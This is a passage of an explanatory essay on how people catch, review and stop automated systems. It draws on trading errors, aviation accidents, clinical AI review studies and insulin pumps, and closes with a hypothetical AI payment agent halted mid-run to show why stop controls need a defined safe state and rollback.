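The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a positive position of just over $1 billion, but the risk screen showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader returned to the order, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30.

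The order ran for about 15 minutes before it was cancelled. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a major European index had fallen by more than 4 per cent. After the trader noticed the error, it took three and a half minutes to stop the order. At the average rate, about $350 million of shares would have been sold in that time. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### What gave people a chance

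Citigroup's trader had time to act partly because the program carrying out the sale was spreading the orders over the rest of the day. It had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the sale. Spreading out a machine's actions gives people more time to catch a mistake, but a firm whose strategy depends on speed may not be able to do this.

Alarms helped less than one might expect, though pilots seem to cope fairly well with a single false one. Boeing had records of 27 cases between 2001 and 2018 in which a 737's stick shaker activated during or shortly after take-off. Crews returned to the airport in 18, diverted in three and continued in five, including Lion Air 043; the outcome of one was unknown. Most of these crews did not also have MCAS pushing the nose down. The NTSB cites research in which several competing alarms narrowed people's attention and led them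 to respond late or in the wrong order.

An earlier mistake at Citigroup shows that staff can miss a fault even when there are only two alerts. In May 2018 a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase and sent part of it again before the market closed, but did not see the rejected sale until afterwards. The firm had bought two million shares with no matching sale, and lost $2.7 million. According to the PRA, its monitoring system neither showed that the two orders belonged together nor put the largest problems first.

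In the successful interventions, people also had an independent idea of what the correct reading should be. The captain of Lion Air 043 compared his instruments with the first officer's, and Citigroup's trader compared the risk screen with a figure worked out from the client's order. The trader's first check failed because the value field only repeated the number typed into the wrong box. Designers who want people to catch errors should therefore give them a second source of information rather than more alarms from the same source, which may do little good.

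More staff can help if they have the right job. The third pilot on Lion Air 043 had no controls to operate and could concentrate on what the aircraft was doing. On Lion Air 610, the first officer had to read a checklist, answer the radio and help diagnose the fault at the same time. But Citigroup had two monitoring teams, and neither warned the trader. Staff on the covering desk needed to know what they had taken over, which alerts required action and whom to call.

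People need to practice for the faults they may face. The FAA's 2018 order gave pilots written instructions but did not require them to try those instructions in a simulator, where they could have learned how hard the controls might be to hold. Knight did rehearse for emergencies. It tested its disaster recovery system over a weekend in October 2011, then accidentally used the test data for live trading on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the specific cause but did not check whether other systems could send bad orders, and it still had no plan for a faulty order router in August 2012.

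None of the three companies had properly measured whether people could respond in time. Boeing had tested pilots without the alarms that would accompany the fault, Knight had no procedure to test, and Citigroup had tested its trading systems one by one, so it had not seen how a mistaken order would pass through all of them. A useful test would recreate the whole fault with ordinary staff on a normal shift who have not been told what to expect.

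The slowest responses matter more than the average. Suppose a fault becomes impossible to correct after ten seconds, and crews in a test take six seconds on average. If one crew in ten takes longer than ten seconds, the human safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time. Training and clearer alarms may bring that figure down, but they could not have made Knight's staff fast enough to enforce a limit that their system might exceed in less than a second.

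## Does expert review improve the machine's decisions?

A doctor reviewing a program's diagnosis usually has more time to think than a pilot or trader facing a fault. The extra time does not guarantee a better decision, because the doctor can overrule correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones.

Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer corrects a share *x* of its errors and spoils a share *y* of its correct answers. Together they are right with probability

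*a*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *a*)*x*

This is higher than *a* only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, which means

*x*/*y* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If the machine is 90 per cent accurate, review improves accuracy only if the share of errors the reviewer corrects is more than nine times the share of correct answers the reviewer spoils. If the machine is 99 per cent accurate, the first share must be more than 99 times the second.

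If a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors adds 50 right answers. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 4 per cent of the machine's correct answers, 36 are lost and accuracy rises from 90 to 91.4 per cent. If the reviewer wrongly changes 8 per cent, 72 are lost and accuracy falls to 87.8 per cent, even though the reviewer still corrects half of the errors. With a machine that gets 990 cases right, even the reviewer with the 4 per cent rate would lower accuracy, from 99 to about 95.5 per cent. To break even, that reviewer could wrongly change only about one correct answer in 200.

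The model weights all mistakes equally. If a correction saves a life and a spoiled answer leads to an unnecessary scan, review may be worth having even when it lowers accuracy. The model also treats *x* and *y* as fixed, but a reviewer who learns to trust the machine will probably spoil fewer answers and correct fewer errors.

A clinician and a machine together may do better than the clinician alone but worse than the machine alone. They may also score well on average even if the clinician misses the machine's most harmful errors.

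### Clinicians usually do better with the machine

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with almost 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, reports that the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women showed only that AI had not reduced cancer detection. It also reports that, in the full trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44 per cent less reading.

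The latest results cover interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer and had no group in which the software decided alone.

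Early results with language models were less encouraging. In 2024 Goh and colleagues reported an experiment in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, and some of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impression, but had not tested either explanation.

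In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and listed where the two disagreed. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did clearly better than doctors with ordinary reference materials.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their answers. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse.

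The scores below measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In the 2025 trial, the gap between the AI alone and the doctors who used it was small enough to be chance.

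Doctors also did better with AI than without it in other recent experiments. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors talked to simulated patients in 260 consultations. They listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with an AI assistant and 62 per cent without one. The group of doctors was small, and one of the researchers has links to the assistant's maker.

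### The machine alone often does better still

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review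 helps least where the machine outperforms people by the most.

The dermatology experiment reports enough detail to calculate *x* and *y*. The program was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, so *x* was 34 per cent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the program was right, so *y* was 10 per cent. The ratio of *x* to *y* was about 3.2. Because the program was right 87.5 per cent of the time, the ratio needed to be above 7 for review to improve its decisions.

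In 61 of those 67 decisions, the physician was wrong before seeing the program's answer and still wrong afterward. Few physicians abandoned a correct answer that the program had also given.

In an experiment that the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023, about 180 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their readings on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although these were based on the same X-rays. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history did improve their readings.

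Doctors also leave good advice unused when they write treatment plans. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American physicians to plan care for cases adapted from real requests to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but worse than many AI systems alone. They often left out appropriate steps the assistant recommended. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above the assistant's, so the physicians' plans and the assistant's recommendations evidently each included appropriate steps that the other lacked.

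### The errors that reviewers miss

A reviewer is most valuable when the machine is badly wrong, and experiments on *automation bias* test that situation. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

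The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time in those 40 cases, so the readers needed a ratio above 2.3. The very experienced readers were slightly above that, at about 2.6. The inexperienced readers had a ratio of about 1 and would have made such a machine's decisions considerably worse. However, a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably not stay in clinical use for long, and readers might trust it less.

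Readers can also make mistakes when the AI flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers that included cancers the AI had missed. The readers found 71 per cent of those cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The sample was small, but the result is worrying because the screen showed no prompt for the readers to question.

Language models have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems on their medical cases and found that the advice could cause severe harm in up to a quarter of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a vital test that the system did not recommend. A doctor can check every line of a plan, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss the test. (Doing nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any of the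 systems.)

Showing physicians the machine's evidence does not reliably protect them from its errors. A source can be about the right disease and the right drug without supporting the machine's answer. Chanda and colleagues examined 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the program was wrong. When none of the cited sources seemed to support the program, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the citations may not have caused the difference. The result still raises doubts about the FDA's independent-review criterion, which relies on doctors to check the basis of a recommendation.

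Training may not be enough either. In a trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure how much the course helped.

### What happens to skill

Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they no longer practise had little direct clinical evidence behind it until 2025, when Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before the hospitals introduced AI and 22.4 per cent of the time in the three months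 after.

An endoscopist who finds fewer growths without AI will also notice fewer of the growths that the AI misses. The Polish rate fell by about a fifth. If *x* fell by the same proportion in the earlier example, from 50 to 40 per cent, the careful reviewer would add only 0.4 percentage points to the machine's accuracy instead of 1.4.

But the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 per cent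 after they stopped. The rate for inexperienced endoscopists rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Both changes could be due to chance.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that abandons the tool than for one that uses it most days and expects its doctors to cope when it fails. The Norwegian trial also lasted long enough for inexperienced doctors to improve through practice, which could have hidden a loss, and several of them did few procedures in the last phase.

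### Better ways to divide the work

Some designs try to raise *x* without raising *y*, and others change which cases the reviewer sees.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer gives a doctor something to compare it with, but there is less evidence than one might expect that this improves decisions. Everett and colleagues found no clear difference in overall scores between doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and those who saw it second, though the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI's analysis was meant to be independent, but the researchers also saw signs that it shifted towards the doctor's answer when the doctor had already pasted that in. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should therefore keep the doctor's answer from the AI, as well as the AI's from the doctor.

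Having the expert read first seems more useful when the machine issues an alert only for a serious disagreement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on German software with a "safety net" that alerts radiologists when they have judged a mammogram normal but the software classifies it as highly suspicious. In about 261,000 examinations, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. They recalled 541 women as a result, and 204 of them had cancer.

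Radiologists sent 8,032 mammograms that the same software had labelled normal for further discussion. They recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer, or about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for the safety net. Screening would have missed those 20 cancers if the software had been able to dismiss the mammograms by itself, although on accuracy alone the radiologists' doubts about the normal label look like a poor use of time.

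Expert review can improve accuracy if the reviewer sees only the cases the machine marks as uncertain. In the earlier example, the machine got 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the reviewer corrected half of its errors but spoiled 8 per cent of its right answers. Reviewing every case therefore lowered accuracy from 90 to 87.8 per cent. Suppose the machine marks 300 cases as uncertain, and these include 70 of its 100 errors. If the same reviewer sees only those 300, they correct 35 errors and spoil about 18 right answers, which raises accuracy to about 91.7 per cent. The risk is that the 30 errors in the other 700 cases reach patients without review.

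Agarwal and colleagues concluded that giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI would usually be best, unless radiologists learned to use AI predictions better. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested a related idea in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, using 324 chest X-rays from a public dataset. The AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with AI were each right about 92 per cent of the time. A sorting program that chose among the three reached 97.5 per cent and sent 38 per cent of the decisions to radiologists. It did just as well when its only input was the disease in question, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning which option was more accurate for each disease.

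However, Sun and colleagues had to combine several radiologists' opinions into one, so an individual radiologist might not fit the pattern. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) points out that developers tune sorting rules on data that resemble the cases they expect, and that the rules' decisions shift when the share of sick patients changes. A rule that works in routine screening may send the wrong cases to the doctor in an emergency department.

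Many European breast-screening programmes already use two radiologists, so AI can replace one of them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong first opinion if that opinion came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader, at 80.8 per cent compared with 85.0 with a human, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting. The same paper describes an earlier Swedish trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection did not fall and the number of independent human readings halved, but radiologists spent some of the saved time in meetings to settle disagreements, because 38 per cent more cases went to arbitration.

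In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 had told participants the right answers as they went along. The person and the AI together tended to do better than either alone when the person got both this feedback and the AI's explanations, but worse when the person got explanations without feedback. None of the studies had randomly varied the feedback, so something else may explain the pattern.

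Reviewers may also fail to learn from feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that misclassified fictitious patients, then showed them results that could have taught them it was wrong. The physicians struggled to learn this. In a real clinic, results often come more slowly and are harder to interpret, and a missed cancer may take years to become apparent.

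### Simulated cases and real patients

Most of these experiments used written or simulated cases, which can mislead in either direction. Someone has already decided what information goes into a written case, so the doctor cannot examine the patient or ask another question. That probably makes the machine look better by comparison. Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. On the other hand, researchers often include many machine errors to have something to measure, whereas a reviewer in a hospital may see hundreds of right answers in a row and be less alert when a wrong one comes.

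There is still little real-world evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviewed 21 studies. Only one was a randomised trial, and none measured patients' health outcomes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. The officers saw about 9,700 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI but was too uncertain to show a benefit.

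Expert reviewers judged that the officers with AI did write better notes and treatment plans. The experts also examined 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert. They rated about 92 per cent of the advice as safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only a fifth of cases, and the experts thought the officers' response unjustified in 72 per cent. Here, as in the dermatology experiment, clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. A better model alone would not have solved that problem. Even so, the system cost about four US cents per patient, so a very small benefit would justify it.

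### Reasons for review other than accuracy

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, legal and ethical considerations aside, a person should take part in a decision at all if they could do best by always following the AI. Those considerations matter a great deal in medicine.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a case about consent to treatment, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A program may pick the treatment with the best average result, but the patient is entitled to choose another, and someone has to explain the options and make sure the patient understands them.

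Context can improve accuracy, as it did for the radiologists who were given a clinical history. But some context, such as a patient's preferences, has no right answer to score against. An 85-year-old may prefer staying at home to spending a month in hospital for a small chance of a cure. That preference is not an error for the machine to correct, and scoring the doctor as wrong for following it would measure the wrong thing.

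Doctors tend to give accountability as the reason for keeping human review. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee family doctors in Germany, most said that responsibility stayed with the physician. Three admitted to a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by a language model's output. Someone owes a harmed patient an explanation, but a doctor can give an honest one only if they had a real part in the decision.

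None of these reasons requires a doctor to recheck every scan. A patient may be better off if the machine reads the image and the doctor spends the time discussing what to do about it. Sánchez reports a recommendation that doctors record why they accept or overrule a machine's advice. England's health service has already received its first negligence claims in which AI may have played a part, so doctors have a legal motive to keep such records. A hospital could later compare the records with patients' outcomes to estimate *x* and *y* for its own staff.

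## Does stopping the system make it safe?

A hospital that stops trusting its mammogram software can switch it off and have two radiologists read every scan again. This takes more time, but switching off the software doesn't itself hurt anyone. Other systems are partway through a task when a person stops them. After a pilot disconnects the autopilot, an airliner in cruise still covers about 250 metres every second. A trading firm still owns whatever its algorithm has bought, and a person whose insulin pump has stopped still needs insulin.

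A stop control makes a system safe only if it brings the system to a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no further harm. For a lift, that means standing still with its brakes on. An aircraft has no safe state until it has landed, so its designers must instead provide a way to hand control to a person or system that can keep it flying.

### Air France 447

The final report of the French investigation agency BEA, published in July 2012, reconstructs a handover that went wrong. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, cruising at 35,000 feet. The captain had just left to rest, leaving two first officers in the cockpit.

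At 02:10:05 the airspeed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The automatic thrust disconnected three seconds later. The flight-control computers also switched to alternate law, a mode in which they no longer prevent a stall. Airbus had designed these responses because an autopilot should not fly on unreliable speed readings. The engines were working, and the crew could have kept the aircraft flying by holding roughly the same nose angle and power until the probes cleared, which took about a minute.

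Instead, the first officer at the controls, Pierre-Cédric Bonin, pulled back on the sidestick. He also struggled to keep the wings level, because the aircraft now rolled more readily than he was used to. It climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 02:10:51, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

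The captain came back just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. A few seconds later the stall warning stopped, because the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed is very low. When Bonin correctly lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, then stopped when he raised the nose. The other first officer tried to take over and pushed his own sidestick forward, but the two sticks are not linked, and he did not realise that Bonin was still pulling back. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

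The BEA found that the crew had made the wrong inputs and never recognised the stall. It also found that they had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the BEA found that the cockpit did not clearly show this to the crew.

The same handover had ended safely before. Air France knew of nine cases between May 2008 and March 2009 in which its A330s or A340s had briefly lost their speed readings in cruise, and it identified six more after the accident. Fifteen safe outcomes sound reassuring, but a handover that failed 18 per cent of the time would still succeed 15 times in a row about once in 20:

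0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

The BEA also found that crews had repeatedly not applied the procedure for lost airspeed and that nobody had noticed. Those flights had landed, so the handover looked safer than it was. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both plan to appeal.

Regulators responded mainly by changing training. Since March 2019, US airline pilots have had to practise full stalls and hand-flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator. That rule was prompted at least as much by another 2009 stall, on a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo. Since December 2019, European pilots have needed a course in recovering from unusual positions before they qualify on their first airliner, with at least five hours of theory and three of practical instruction. In 2013 the FAA also urged airlines to let pilots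 fly by hand more often when conditions allow.

That policy helps least at the altitude where Air France 447 got into trouble. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, air traffic control separates aircraft vertically by as little as 1,000 feet, so crews normally have to keep automatic altitude control engaged in level cruise. They practise hand-flying at these altitudes mostly in simulators, where they expect something to go wrong.

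### Machines that take over from people

Some newer systems instead take control when the pilot cannot act. Garmin's Autoland, for small aircraft, picks an airport, informs air traffic control and lands. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency since certification in May 2020.

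In December 2025, a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado and Autoland switched itself on. According to the operator, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They let the system land the aircraft while they watched, ready to take over. Autoland's main purpose is to save people when no pilot is able to fly, and one successful landing with two pilots standing by is weak evidence that it can. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that such an emergency occurred in 2024, when the pilot of another King Air died of a cardiac arrest and a passenger had to land the plane, which they did safely. For someone who cannot fly, disconnecting the autopilot is close to the worst thing to do.

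The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US fighter jets compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain and warns the pilot of an imminent crash. If the pilot does not respond, it pulls the aircraft up and then gives back control. It waits until almost the last moment to avoid interrupting a pilot who is flying low on purpose. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. Counting a pilot as saved means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious.

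Automatic takeover suits cases where the person has failed and the machine still works, and disconnection suits cases where the machine has failed and the person can still take over. Neither works well when both have failed, as on Air France 447, where the autopilot had lost its speed readings and the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing.

### Cancelled orders and open positions

After Knight Capital stopped its faulty system, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, because cancelling orders does not undo completed trades.

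RTS 6 deals with this separately, in Article 14 on business continuity. A firm must plan how to shut an algorithm down, write a policy for using the kill function, and have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. It must be able to shut the algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. The firm must also test these arrangements every year and train staff in them.

Suppose a firm's algorithm buys €10 million of shares and is about to sell €10 million of index futures to offset most of the loss if the market falls. Someone presses the kill button between the two trades. The firm now owns the shares with no protection, and a 2 per cent fall would cost it €200,000. Selling the shares quickly may also push their price down. The button stops the algorithm from making the position bigger, but a person still has to decide whether to sell the shares, and how quickly, or sell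 the futures by hand, and needs to know what the algorithm was trying to do.

### When many firms stop at once

On 6 May 2010 many firms stopped trading for good reasons, and together they made the market's fall worse. The joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, starts with a fund that began selling stock index futures at 2:32 p.m. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of those futures fell about 3 per cent. Trading looked busy, but in one 14-second period fast traders handled more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the volume, and bought only about 200 more than they sold.

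The fall spread to individual shares. Prices moved so quickly that many firms' systems paused automatically. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) summarises the official finding that most participants halted because the price change had triggered hard risk limits, while some fast traders kept going because their algorithms still predicted a profit. Other firms suspected that their price data were wrong. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) points out that these firms work on thin margins and depend on accurate data, so they thought it prudent to withdraw.

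Each firm's pause protected that firm but also removed a buyer. Suppose 20 firms each offer to buy 5,000 shares at about €20. An investor can then sell 30,000 shares at about that price. If 15 of the firms withdraw, only the first 25,000 shares sell at about €20, and the last 5,000 go to whoever is left, at whatever price they offer.

In 2010 the only offers left for some shares were *stub quotes*, absurd prices that dealers posted to meet a formal duty to quote but did not intend to trade at. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, and shares in a few other companies sold for nearly $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices had returned to sensible levels. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but only those at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at half price had to bear the loss.

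The five-second pause in the futures market worked much better. The main difference was that it stopped everyone from trading, so nobody could sell into an empty market. When firms withdrew from shares one by one, the exchanges stayed open and orders to sell at any price kept arriving.

Regulators have since tried to limit how easily dealers can withdraw from the market. The SEC banned stub quotes later in 2010. In the EU, a firm whose algorithms act as a market maker, continuously offering both to buy and to sell, must agree with the exchange to do so for at least half of trading hours. The duty does not apply in exceptional circumstances, including technical problems that stop the firm from managing its risks. This exception is necessary because a firm with a broken algorithm should not have to keep it running, but it means the duty may not apply on days when other investors most need it.

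### An insulin pump's fallback

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An automated insulin delivery system measures their glucose every few minutes and adjusts the dose from a pump. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose within an hour or two, while too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Because pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, ketoacidosis can begin within hours if delivery stops completely.

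So when the automation fails, these systems normally return to a *basal rate*, a steady background dose of insulin that the patient and clinic have programmed in advance, rather than switching off. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the protocol for a trial of one such system, has the pump make this change within 30 minutes of losing the sensor signal. If the pump carried on with its last instruction, it might keep giving a large dose meant for a high reading, or keep withholding insulin because of a low one. While the sensor still works, the pump suspends insulin if glucose falls to 4.3 millimoles per litre or is dropping fast. The safe state therefore depends on the patient's condition when the automation stops, and suspending insulin all night would be unsafe even if an hour's suspension were safe.

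The fallback also depends on someone having programmed the right basal (background) insulin rate. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a poorly set basal rate can leave patients with glucose that stays too high or too low. If a patient needs 20 units of background insulin a day, or 0.83 an hour, and the programmed rate is 25 per cent too high, the pump gives about 1.7 units too many over eight hours of sleep. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, the excess lowers it by about 4, enough to take someone from a healthy 7 to a dangerous 3.

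While the automation works, it may correct for the wrong rate every few minutes, so the patient has little reason to notice the error. The wrong rate causes harm when the sensor fails. Pilots who rarely fly by hand are in a similar position, because the manual skills they need as a backup get worse without use.

Patients also have to know which mode the system is in. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, an Austrian position paper, says that the basal rate keeps the risk of ketoacidosis low, but recommends close glucose checks because nothing is adjusting the dose. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* would require a very clear display of whether the automation is on. It also says that patients should be able to pause the control safely for at least 15 minutes for planned stops, such as changing a sensor, after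 which it should restart by itself or prompt them to restart it. A designer can test that requirement more easily than a general instruction to stop safely.

### An AI agent stopped halfway through a payment run

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to pay 200 suppliers €2,000 each. For every invoice the agent checks the details, sends the order to the bank, and marks the invoice as paid in the company's accounts. Partway through, an employee sees something odd and presses stop. The agent halts at once, leaving the payments like this:

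| State of the payment | Number | What a person has to do |
|---|---:|---|
| Bank has paid and the accounts are up to date | 117 | Check for wrong recipients and ask for any money back |
| Bank has paid but the accounts still list the invoice as unpaid | 2 | Correct the accounts before anyone restarts |
| Agent has sent the order but the bank has not confirmed it | 1 | Ask the bank |
| Not started | 80 | Pay the urgent ones by hand |

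If someone restarts the agent from the accounts, it will pay two or perhaps three suppliers twice, but if nobody restarts it, 80 suppliers will wait for their money. Either outcome would comply with a law that required only a stop button.

Software engineers have begun to describe this problem for AI agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its memory, which a developer can always restore to an earlier state, from what it has changed in the world. Reading an invoice leaves nothing to undo, but some actions are impossible or impractical to reverse. The paper proposes a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which a company can calculate from an agent's tools before the task begins. This is useful to know in advance, but a ratio that counted every tool equally would reveal little about how much harm the agent could do, since an agent with nine harmless tools and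 one that sends money would score 0.9.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a fuller kind of stop, in which the system returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint, then works through a list of everything the agent has done since and takes a compensating action for each step where one exists. It would delete a wrong entry in the accounts or ask for a refund of a payment, though the recipient may refuse. Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because they had complete records and the authority to do so, but a company trying to recover money from a fraudster has no such authority.

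Few agents can do even part of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that fewer agents supported rollback than any other capability it examined, and that even fewer could undo effects such as payments. When an agent acts, it has to record what reversing the action would require, so a company cannot add the ability after something has gone wrong.

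A law that requires a stop control should therefore also require the company to define the safe state. For the payment run, this might mean that no new payment starts, the agent loses its access to the bank, and every order already sent has a known status. The stop also has to cover any payments the agent has scheduled for next week, because the bank will make them whether or not the agent is running.

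The duty should specify who may use the control. Anyone on board can start Autoland, because waiting for the right person could be fatal and an unnecessary landing does little harm. By the same reasoning, any employee who sees the agent pay the wrong account should be able to stop it. But before the agent is restarted, a designated person should compare the accounts with the bank's records, much as a designated member of staff has to re-enable an algorithm that a throttle has disabled.

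Someone also needs to take responsibility for tasks in progress. In this case, someone in finance should receive the list of unpaid invoices, most urgent first, and be able to pay them without the agent. If the company has dismissed everyone who knew how to do this, it has no fallback.

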